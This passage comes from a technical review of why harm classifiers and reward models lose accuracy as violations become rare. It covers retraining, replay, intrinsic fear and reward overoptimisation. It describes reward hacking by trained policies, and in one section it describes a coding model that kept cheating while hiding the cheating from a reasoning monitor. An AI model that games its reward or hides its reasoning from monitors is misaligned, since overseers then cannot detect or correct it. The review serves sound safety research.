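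The correction adds the same amount to every output's log-odds, so it keeps the outputs in the same order and has the same effect as moving the threshold. It therefore cannot make the classifier better at telling violations from acceptable outputs. To get back to 71% precision at a violation rate of 0.1% without losing recall, the classifier would have to lower its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.04%. The correction also assumes that violations have become rarer without changing in character. That assumption is false in the earlier example, where training removed most of the obvious violations but only half of the subtle ones.

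Developers also need to know the new violation rate, which they cannot learn from the classifier's own flags. The original scores must also be accurate probabilities, and often they are not. Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between guard models' confidence and their accuracy. Of the six models they tested on prompts, WildGuard had the smallest gap, at 14.4 percentage points, and several of the models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence.

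One method they tried for closing this gap estimates a guard model's bias from its average output on a batch of unlabelled items. It made the average gap larger for all six models, and WildGuard's grew to 21.3 points. The researchers suspect the share of harmful prompts varied too much between test sets. Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a high average score comes from a biased classifier or from a batch with many violations.

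### Forgetting during continued training

Some of the clearest demonstrations of a classifier forgetting come from 2018 research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading method for generating images. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell real images from fakes, and the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is therefore in a similar position to a harm classifier, with fakes in place of violations.

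In standard GAN training, the discriminator is trained only on real images and the generator's newest fakes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, illustrated the consequences with points on a plane instead of images. The real points formed eight clusters in a circle. The generator put all its fakes in one place until the discriminator learned to reject them, then moved on around the circle. Eventually it came back to where it had started, and the discriminator no longer rejected the fakes there. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, saw the same circling and found that after 3,500 rounds of training, the discriminator accepted fakes from round 3,000 as real.

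A simpler example in the same paper shows how this happens. All the real data sit at zero on a line, and the current fake is somewhere to the right. The discriminator is trained only to score zero higher than the fake, and it does this best with a score that falls steadily from left to right. But every point to the left of zero then scores higher than the real data, including points where the generator produced earlier fakes. Training doesn't lower the scores there because no current example comes from that side. When Thanh-Tung and Tran kept one old fake on the left in the training data, the discriminator learned a peak at zero instead.

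Liang and colleagues also tested directly for forgetting, using images of handwritten digits. They saved 70,000 fakes at regular intervals while a GAN was training, then trained a single new discriminator on one set after another without showing it the earlier sets again. Its accuracy on the previous set dropped steeply each time it moved to the next. The drop was smaller when they used elastic weight consolidation, a technique that discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier sets.

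In the eight-cluster problem, the same technique raised the average quality score of the generator's output from 2.8 to 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for real data. This suggests that forgetting contributed to the low score. However, a penalty on large weights, which stores nothing about the past, raised the score to 6.0, so part of the gain may have come from restraining the discriminator in general.

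Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, reported an especially large loss. They trained an image classifier to pick out one of ten kinds of object from the rest, and changed the object every 1,000 steps. At each change, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, and it dropped substantially even when the first object returned. But this test exaggerates the danger for a harm classifier. Each change switched the correct label for the previous object from "yes" to "no", so the classifier had to unlearn its old answer. A harm classifier doesn't have to do this, because a threat is still labelled a violation after the policy stops making threats.

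The comparison with GANs is also imperfect because a discriminator always has plenty of fakes, while a harm classifier may receive hardly any violations. Fakes are easy to produce and need no human labeller, because anything the generator produces is fake by definition. The shortage of violations could make the harm classifier's problem worse than the discriminator's, since a classifier that labels everything acceptable is perfectly accurate on a batch with no violations.

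Other differences favour the harm classifier. Many harm classifiers are built on language models that have already learned a great deal about threats, weapons and abuse, whereas the discriminators in these experiments were trained from scratch. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that forgetting depended on the network's design, and that an image-specialised network trained on faces forgot less than a simpler network trained on digits. Chen and colleagues point out that if the generator became perfect, the best discriminator would give every image a score of 0.5 and would not need to remember anything. A harm classifier never reaches that point, because violations still differ from acceptable outputs when violations are rare.

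The GAN experiments show that a classifier can forget when its training data follow a changing opponent, and that the opponent can then return to old behaviour. They cannot be used to predict how fast a harm classifier would forget, because that depends on how much old data its developers keep in the training set and how much each round of training changes the weights.

### Changes in the policy's internal representations

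When a language model reads or writes a text, it computes lists of numbers that represent the text, called embeddings. Small classifiers that take these numbers as input, often called probes, need little extra compute because the language model has already done most of the computation. But when developers update the language model, the same text may produce a different embedding, and a frozen probe then receives unfamiliar inputs even if the policy's behaviour has not changed.

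Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026). They used two Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. They then imitated an update by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments, where *σ* is the amount of noise in each number.

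The classifier's AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90. With *σ* below 0.01 it lost less than 5%, but at 0.028 it had fallen to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%, and the classifier made 72% of its mistakes with more than 80% confidence. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds the results, and its confidence is high when the total is far from zero in either direction. Noise can move the total far onto the wrong side of zero, which makes the classifier wrong with high confidence. A developer who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

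The researchers also found toxic and harmless comments harder to separate with the model trained to follow instructions. About 19% of comments lay closer to the centre of the wrong group, compared with 12% for the base model, which had no such training. The researchers attribute the difference to instruction training, but the instruction-trained model was also larger, with 4 billion parameters to the base model's 0.6 billion, so size could explain some or all of the difference.

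The simulated updates have more serious problems. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of *σ* = 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree. But their formula adds separate noise to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding, so the total noise has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. That turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they shifted every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Their formulas do not explain this result, because such a shift should change all the scores almost equally and leave their order, and therefore the AUC, nearly intact. The study also used only one dataset, one type of classifier and one random seed, which is too little evidence to treat its thresholds as safety limits.

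Real updates did much less damage in the one direct comparison available here. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was instruction-trained, and the other was distilled, meaning it was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. On XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so some probes did slightly better on the successor. On a second set of prompts, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

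The models' internal numbers had changed considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If a turn of *θ* degrees were the only change, a probe would keep cos *θ* of the separation between the two groups, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes actually kept 88% to 98% of it.

Those angles describe group averages, so they can't be compared with the noise that Sahoo and colleagues added to individual comments. But Tsatsos also measured how far distillation moved individual prompts, and his figures correspond to about 16 to 38 degrees, similar to the 31 degrees of simulated noise that destroyed the other classifier. The important difference is probably that the noise moved every comment at random, while a real update moves similar texts in similar ways and keeps most of the pattern that a probe relies on.

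Even so, an unchanged AUC is not enough to show that a probe is safe to reuse. If an update raised or lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but the old threshold would give a different recall and false-positive rate. In the second set, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not.

In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that versions trained only by reinforcement learning had moved at most about one degree from their base models. That may not hold when the training targets the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training language models to lower a probe's harm score. With a frozen probe, the score fell but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful answers became much less common, and a new probe trained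 on the finished model was about as accurate as one trained on the original.

For each update, the researchers ran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts through the current model and adjusted the probe to fit the new numbers. Developers who have stored their labelled examples can therefore repair this kind of damage no matter how rare violations become, but the repaired probe will be no better at detecting violations unlike any of the stored ones.

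## Does retraining on the current policy's outputs solve the problem?

If a classifier fails because its examples came from an earlier policy, it can be retrained on labeled outputs from the current one. Dai and colleagues did this in 2023, running three rounds of Safe RLHF on the same language model. The model became much safer, but from the second round on they had to look for new prompts because it already answered most of their existing safety prompts harmlessly.

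### How Safe RLHF trains and uses its cost model

Crowdworkers marked each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and said which was more harmful. A separate set of helpfulness comparisons was used to train a reward model.

The cost model gives each response a cost *C*, which should be above zero for an unsafe response and below zero for a safe one. Training reduces the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

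loss = −ln *σ*(*C*<sub>worse</sub> − *C*<sub>better</sub>) − ln *σ*(*s*<sub>worse</sub> × *C*<sub>worse</sub>) − ln *σ*(*s*<sub>better</sub> × *C*<sub>better</sub>)

Here "worse" means the more harmful response of the pair, *s* is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones. If the worse response is unsafe with a cost of 2 and the better one is safe with a cost of −1, the loss is about 0.5. Swapping the two costs raises it to about 6.5.

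The policy then learns to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. If *J<sub>R</sub>* is the average reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* is the average cost plus a safety margin that the developers choose, the aim is to

maximise *J<sub>R</sub>* subject to *J<sub>C</sub>* ≤ 0

Training enforces the limit with a multiplier *λ*, which is never negative. The policy minimises −*J<sub>R</sub>* + *λJ<sub>C</sub>*, while *λ* grows when *J<sub>C</sub>* is above zero and shrinks when *J<sub>C</sub>* is below zero. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

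The multiplier depends entirely on the cost model. If the policy starts producing a kind of violation that the cost model scores as safe, the average cost doesn't rise, and neither does the penalty.

### What happened over three rounds

The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful and harmless responses in roughly equal numbers. In each round, the current policy wrote three to six responses to every prompt, crowdworkers judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then retrained the policy. On a fixed evaluation set, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third.

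By the same figures, about one in two responses to the evaluation prompts was harmful at the start, and about one in 41 at the end. Because violations were becoming scarcer, researchers attacked the model by hand from round two onward and added the prompts that succeeded. The violations available for retraining then depended on people's skill at finding them as well as on the policy.

Dai and colleagues also reported how accurate each round's cost model was, along with the accuracy of a single model trained on data from all three rounds:

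| Test accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One model for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling safe from unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Picking the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

The 11-point drop in the first row may reflect harder test data rather than a classifier that got worse as violations became rare. Each round had its own test data, and the later rounds included prompts that people had chosen because the model failed on them. A cost model of unchanged quality would probably score lower on such data. The second row hardly changes between rounds, which also counts against a general decline. Measuring drift cleanly would require testing every round's cost model on every round's test data, and the published accuracies don't include that comparison.

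The all-rounds model's result is also hard to interpret. The model scored 85.8%, about three points below the 88.7% average of the three single-round models, each tested on its own round's data. That comparison assumes the all-rounds test set drew equally on the three rounds. The gap could mean that one model struggled to cover three different sets of responses, or only that the test set contained a larger share of the harder responses.

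### Do comparisons make harmless answers look harmful?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that training a cost model on comparisons between responses can make it less accurate. Even when both responses are harmless, a comparison trains the model to give one of them a higher cost. A prompt with *k* responses has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* safety labels, so six responses yield 15 comparisons and 6 labels. On this account, the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a harmless response's cost above zero, the threshold for harm. The problem would get worse as the policy improved, because more pairs would consist of two safe responses.

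This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both safety labels in every comparison. With six responses, each label therefore enters the loss five times. Suppose all the responses in a group are safe and the highest cost among them has reached zero. Each comparison that ranks that response as more harmful pushes its cost up with a force of at most 1/2, while the safety label in the same comparison pushes it down with a force of 1/2, so the comparisons can't outweigh the labels in this way. The objection would be stronger if each label counted only once.

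The Safe RLHF cost model does misjudge some replies, though. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply was to call a locksmith or wait, the model gave that reply a cost of 0.80, where any cost above zero counts as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues also say that the model responds to alarming words instead of meaning, which seems a better explanation of both examples.

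Pandit and colleagues' cost model drops the comparisons and learns only from safe and unsafe labels. It agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried a similar approach, using a plain safety classifier's score as the cost, and found it much less effective at making the policy harmless. But the two teams used different training data and rules. Pandit and colleagues mark a response unsafe if it could help a malicious user, whatever the real user intended. The conflicting results therefore don't settle whether developers should keep the comparisons.

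### Overoptimisation against a fixed score

Retraining matters most when the policy is learning to exploit the classifier's errors. Training raises the score that developers choose to optimise, and at first a higher score usually means better responses. Continued training can lead the policy to responses that the scoring model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

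In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a fixed reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate test of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

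*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can fit its training data well and still fail in this way. When a cost model fails like this, the policy produces harmful responses that the cost model rates as harmless. In an early case, the Road Runner agent died in the corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger.

### Retraining works for answer quality

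*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated at every step. The policies were small language models learning to solve mathematics problems, and the reward model was given the correct answer when it judged each solution. With the fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on one test dropped from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, just as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With the updated reward model, accuracy kept improving.

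For the policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy over five tests started at about 55%. By the end of training, it had risen to 58.0% with the updated reward model and fallen to 29.2% with the fixed one. The paper gives the latter average as 38.9%, which does not match its own five scores. A second small model showed the same pattern.

Updating the reward model made it harder to exploit but not noticeably more accurate on a standard test. The fixed model scored 89.4%, and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout. A developer looking only at these scores would not have guessed that training against the fixed model would ruin the policy.

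However, only half of the update data came from the policy. For each problem, a rule-based checker picked one of the policy's correct solutions. Another language model then rewrote that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that it was wrong. Hong and colleagues could do this because mathematics has checkable answers, but few kinds of harm have a comparable checker. The mathematics checker was right 96% of the time when it marked a solution correct, and using it alone as the reward gave 57.5%, almost as good as the full method.

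Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed the Safe RLHF procedure more closely. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a large reward model compared the answers in place of human judges, and a much smaller reward model was trained on those preferences. The policy was then trained against the small model, and the large model measured the actual quality of its answers.

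Repeated retraining helped when each round's policy started again from the original one, regardless of how the labels were combined. A policy trained against the first round's reward model collapsed in true quality once it moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies could move equally far without collapsing. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

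The researchers also varied which labels they used. Training on the labels from all rounds gave better policies than training on the latest round alone. That could be because old labels cover behaviour that new ones miss, or because there were four times as many labels. A third version mixed labels from all rounds but kept the total the same as in a single round. It did only slightly better than using the latest labels, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the amount of data.

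Their experiment showed that an overoptimised policy is hard to repair. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead of returning to the original one, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. The experiment could not show whether a reward model forgets, because each round trained its reward model afresh from the same untrained model.

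*Cooper* and the study by Wolf and colleagues both measured the quality of answers, not harm. This limits how much they can help a developer whose policy has almost stopped producing violations.

### A safe policy gives the classifier less to compare

However good a policy becomes, some of its answers will be better than others. Sixteen solutions to a hard problem may include some that are wrong, and sixteen summaries of an article will differ in quality, so a judge can keep supplying comparisons that teach the reward model what makes an answer better. But sixteen answers from a safe policy may all follow the rules, and ranking them gives the classifier no examples of violations.

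Figures from Safe RLHF show roughly how large this difference is. If the policy writes four responses to each prompt, each with the same independent chance of being harmful, about 87% of prompts would receive both safe and unsafe responses at the original harm rate of 53.08%. That share would fall to about 9% at a harm rate of 2.45%, and to 0.4% at a rate of 0.1%. In practice, violations tend to cluster on a few prompts, so the true shares would probably be lower.

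*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that depends on contrasts of this kind. It improves a reward model using the policy's own responses, without new human labels. A second output of the reward model predicts the average score for each prompt. Training then raises the scores of responses above this average and lowers the scores of those below it, leaving out responses too close to the average. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with it also improved.

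Wang and colleagues discard any prompt whose responses all fall on the same side of their average, because it offers no contrast. Few prompts are discarded when training for general quality, since responses to one prompt usually fall on both sides of their average. If the dividing line were instead the boundary between safe and unsafe, a safe policy would leave almost nothing to train on. Keeping the average would avoid this shortage, but it would teach the model that the less cautious responses are bad even when all of them are harmless.

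The method also cannot correct a confident mistake. The reward model's own scores determine which responses count as good, so if the model overrates a response, the update raises that response's score further.

A safe policy's outputs can still help reduce false alarms. They contain plenty of acceptable responses, including some that look alarming, and labelling these can teach the classifier not to flag them. Retraining on them should therefore help precision more than recall. This is an inference from how classifiers learn, since none of these experiments measured precision and recall separately for a harm classifier.

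Retraining also works better for violations the policy is exploiting than for those it has abandoned. If the policy is exploiting an error in the classifier, training rewards the missed violation and makes it more common. The Road Runner agent's deaths became so common that anyone labelling recent frames would have found plenty of examples. An abandoned violation no longer appears in fresh outputs, so the classifier may be losing the ability to recognise it without those outputs revealing the problem.

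### Giving old labels new weights

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old ones to suit the current policy, as described earlier. This is called importance weighting. For a comparison between responses *a* and *b*, the weight is

*w* = (*π*<sub>now</sub>(*a*) × *π*<sub>now</sub>(*b*)) / (*π*<sub>start</sub>(*a*) × *π*<sub>start</sub>(*b*))

where *π*<sub>now</sub> and *π*<sub>start</sub> are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to a response. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons gives the same result as training on comparisons of the current policy's own responses.

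In practice, the weights vary so widely that a few comparisons can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights until the correction was very mild, mainly by raising each one to the power of 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million to less than 1.02.

Ackermann and colleagues' method did improve the policies. A larger reward model preferred a one-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after training with the method. But the method also changed another part of training. Ordinary training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, and the method reset that point each time the reward model was retrained. In a single-run comparison, the preference rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with the reset alone, and 71.7% with the full method, so about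 two-thirds of the gain came without any reweighting.

Importance weighting would train a harm classifier to ignore the violations that the policy has stopped producing, even though their labels are still stored. Suppose safety training has made a harmful response a thousand times less likely and left the harmless response in the same comparison unchanged. The weight of that comparison is then 1/1,000. This is sensible if the classifier only has to judge the current policy, but dangerous if old violations may return.

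Reweighting can't help either if a new kind of violation resembles nothing in the old data, because it only changes how much weight already labelled responses get.

### Retraining can lead to new exploits

Baldo and colleagues tested whether fixing a reward model's known errors protects it. During training, they had collected a list of 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage in the counselling model, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of these habits and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it.

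The new policy also exploited the retrained reward model. Its score on the separate test rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, and most of the habits it developed were not on the first list. Again, the exploitation did not show up in ordinary test accuracy, which was 78.48% for the original reward model and 78.61% for the retrained one.

The new comparisons may have been weaker than necessary because a preferred reply also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. The retrained model could therefore inherit any errors that were not on the list. Fresh human judgements might have worked better. Still, the experiment shows that training on 15,000 examples of known exploits can fail to prevent new ones.

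The alternative was to change the score during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's recent responses, looked for suspicious habits that the reward model was encouraging, and described at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model checked every response against the current list of habits, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5. The counselling model finished training with an average mark of 3.84 under this method, compared with 3.39 when it was trained with the fixed reward model alone.

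The system is designed to drop a penalty from its list once no sampled response shows the habit it targets. This is harmless for an annoying turn of phrase, and the language model can write the penalty again if the habit comes back. For a serious violation, it would remove the safeguard because the safeguard had worked. Baldo and colleagues also point out that their method can find a problem only after the policy has begun to show it.

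### When the policy and its evaluator change together

In several of these methods, the evaluator (the model that scores the policy) changes along with the policy during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and warns that if the policy and evaluator adapt only to each other, both can settle into the same error. The policy's score is then high, the evaluator's outputs match its own labels, and nothing inside the loop reveals the error.

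In one experiment, a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well at first. When researchers made its verdict part of the training reward, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor retrained only on reasoning it had already approved would have had little chance of noticing.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE* that a video generator collapsed despite constant retraining of its reward model. The reward model scored unfinished videos inside the generator. With the reward model held constant, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Refitting the reward model to the generator's latest videos did not by itself prevent this. In one run with refitting, the movement score fell from 84 at step 350 to 17 at step 450. A lower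 learning rate only delayed the collapse.

Their full method, which was still at 87 after 600 steps, trained the generator to match the score of a good real video for the same prompt, rather than to get the highest possible score. It also trained the generator to keep its internal features close to those of that video.

The reward model also trained on stored real videos that people had judged to be poor. Su and colleagues argue that these are needed because the generator's outputs eventually become hard to tell from good real videos. A reward model trained only to separate those two groups then has little left to learn, but it can still learn the difference between good and poor real videos. A harm classifier faces much the same problem once its policy stops producing violations. However, their main comparison varied the generator's objectives and not the reward model's training data, so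 it doesn't show how much the poor videos contributed.

In a harm classifier, a shared error could begin with a single disguised violation. If the classifier, or a similar model, supplies the labels, it marks the violation safe. The next classifier learns from that label, and the policy receives no penalty for producing more such violations. Human labels can break this cycle, but only if people review responses the classifier passed as well as those it flagged.

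Fixed examples with trusted labels offer another outside check. In the probe experiments described earlier, every update reused the same stored texts, so the classifier never depended on the policy for examples of harm.

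## Can replaying past failures keep the classifier accurate?

A classifier can keep learning from violations that the policy no longer produces if developers store old examples and mix them into later training, a method called replay. Replay is a sensible defence against forgetting, but it works only if training uses the stored violations far more often than random sampling would. Most of the evidence comes from game-playing agents and language models, because few researchers have tested replay on a harm classifier without changing other things at the same time.

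### Intrinsic fear

Intrinsic fear, an early method of this kind, was first posted in 2016. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe it in full in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring.

A DQN already replays past experiences by training on random samples from a buffer. But the buffer usually holds only recent experiences, so once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, newer experiences replace the old catastrophes. The agent then no longer trains on examples that discourage the actions that caused them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalised experiences are no longer in the buffer. Even keeping every experience only delays the problem, since catastrophes make up an ever smaller share of the buffer.

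Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts how likely the agent is to reach a catastrophe within a few steps. It is a harm classifier with its own memory, and it works like this:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the software puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is called the fear radius.
2. The earlier states from that episode go into a separate safe buffer.
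3. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer.
4. The agent trains towards a target that is lower when the fear model gives the next state a high score.

The target is

*r* + max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*) − *λF*(*s*′)

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received, max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*) is the most future reward it expects from the next state *s*′, and *F*(*s*′) is the fear model's score between 0 and 1. The fear factor *λ* sets the size of the penalty, and the researchers raised it gradually from zero.

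A penalty like this could make an agent too timid, so the researchers calculated how much reward the agent might lose. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the best possible policy spends at most a share *ε* of its time in danger states. The penalty would lower that policy's reward by at most *λε* per step. An agent that maximises penalised reward must do at least as well as that policy under the penalty, and its actual reward is never lower than its penalised reward. Its actual reward is therefore at most *λε* per step below the best policy's. With *λ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

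The guarantee is weak when the best way to play is close to disaster. With *λ* = 40, which the researchers used in one game, the guarantee holds even if the agent loses all its reward once *ε* reaches 2.5%. It also assumes that the fear model is accurate. A second bound allows for errors that shrink with more training examples, but the appendix adds a term for how far the agent's behaviour has shifted between updates of the fear model. More examples do not reduce that term.

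### What the fear model achieved

The researchers designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. A player stands on a hill and earns more for being higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began to always move uphill, and fell. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short fear radius survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave warnings only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover, so the researchers widened the radius to 20.

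They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary agents in all three, but they didn't always lose clearly fewer lives. They lost fewer in Asteroids but lost lives about as often in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. Better memory can't explain that gain, because the ordinary agent had never learned a good policy to forget. The penalty probably helped by giving the agent guidance before it had scored any points.

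On the two toy games, Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often to the agent itself, without a fear model, but this did no better than ordinary training. They did not test a fear model trained on random samples from memory, so their results don't show how much the half-and-half batches contributed, though a calculation shows why they should matter.

### Why random sampling is not enough

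Suppose a developer has stored 200 violations and the policy has since produced a million safe outputs. If the classifier trains on random batches of 256, the average batch contains 0.05 violations, and about 19 batches in 20 contain none. A classifier that labels every output safe would be right 99.98% of the time, so training does little to preserve its ability to recognize violations.

Reserving part of every batch for violations solves this but has two side effects, which grow with the size of the reserved part:

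| Share of each batch reserved for violations | Violations per batch | Times each violation appears per million training examples | True chance of a violation when the score is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sampling) | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 50 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 26 | 500 | 0.18% |
| 50% | 128 | 2,500 | 0.02% |

The last column is calculated assuming that the real violation rate is still 200 per million and that the classifier's scores are accurate for its training data. Because half of each training batch is violations, the scores are far too high for real traffic. The earlier formula for a changed violation rate corrects them by subtracting about 8.5 from the log-odds. Lipton and colleagues used the uncorrected score as their penalty, so a state that is equally common in both buffers would score 50%, even if it hardly ever leads to a catastrophe. This extra caution may be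 acceptable in training, but on a live service it would be a mistake to read the score as the chance that a user has broken the rules.

The other side effect is overfitting. A network trained on the same 200 violations 2,500 times each can memorise their wording without learning what makes them harmful, and so recognise all 200 but miss a paraphrase. Developers can check for this by keeping some of the stored violations out of training and measuring recall on those. They can also reduce the repetition by reserving a smaller share of each batch for stored violations. A 10% share cuts it by four-fifths and still puts about 26 violations in every batch.

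Neither step makes up for a lack of variety in the stored examples. The Space Invaders agent produced many examples of shooting one barrier and none of shooting the other two, so changing the sampling rate would not have added the missing ones.

### How much to replay

The smallest share in that table has a precedent in text generation. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, trained a language model against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the model's text from human writing. On average, one discriminator gave the model's current text a 23% chance of being human, but text from one training round earlier a 31% chance. To help the discriminator keep recognizing older text, the researchers replaced 1% of its training examples with stored samples, a share they took from earlier research on lifelong learning.

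Removing the stored samples made almost no difference to the finished language model, whose main score on a question-writing task was 20.55 with them and 20.52 without. Scialom and colleagues did not report whether the samples helped the discriminator recognise old text, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against a 1% share. Their buffer also covered only recent training steps, whereas a harm classifier may need to recognise a violation years after training on it.

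Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a larger share of replayed examples in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained the language model Mistral-7B on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Without replay, the proportion of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 52.1% to 69.6%. When they mixed 500 stored safety examples into every 5,000 task examples, it fell to 1.0%.

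But the model also refused far more safe look-alikes, 66.4% compared with 13.0% originally. The stored examples consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. In a smaller comparison using a variant of the method, the researchers stored equal numbers of each. The model's refusal rate on safe look-alikes was then 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but its compliance rate on harmful requests was 1 to 6 points higher.

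These results are about a language model's answers, but a classifier faces a similar risk. If its developers replay violations without including safe examples that look similar, it may learn to flag anything that resembles a violation.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried training the model to reproduce its original outputs on the stored prompts, instead of teaching it the stored answers. The model then stayed close to its original behavior, complying with 46.7% of harmful requests and refusing 18.1% of safe look-alikes. Classifier developers can likewise either replay old violations with human labels or train the new classifier to match the old one's scores. Matching the scores needs no labels, but it preserves the old classifier's mistakes along with what it got right.

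### Smaller updates in place of a store

Changing less of the classifier at each update may reduce forgetting without storing past examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard model on GPT-2, a small language model, and updated it on ten kinds of jailbreak, one after another. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After each update, the guard caught every test prompt of the kind it had just learned.

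The paper concludes that the guard also still detects earlier attacks, but its test can't show this. The researchers tested the guard on each kind of attack only after updating it for that kind. They would have needed to run the final guard on all ten kinds. The update examples were also all attacks, so a guard that had only learned to flag oddly formatted text could have scored just as well.

There is better evidence that small updates preserve the guard's performance on ordinary prompts. In separate runs, each with one kind of attack, the guard's F1 score on 954 ordinary prompts was about 85% after updates with LoRA and 80% after updates to all the weights. Both versions caught nearly all the new attacks. Developers could combine small updates with replay.

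### Which examples to replay

Old violations are not all equally easy to remember, so it may be wasteful to replay them equally often. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, give priority to the cases a model handles worst. They trained a language model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The model learned nine kinds of attack in sequence, with a store of 60 examples, each pairing a safe response with an unsafe one. For each stored example, the software calculates a margin:

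*m* = ln P(safe response) − ln P(unsafe response)

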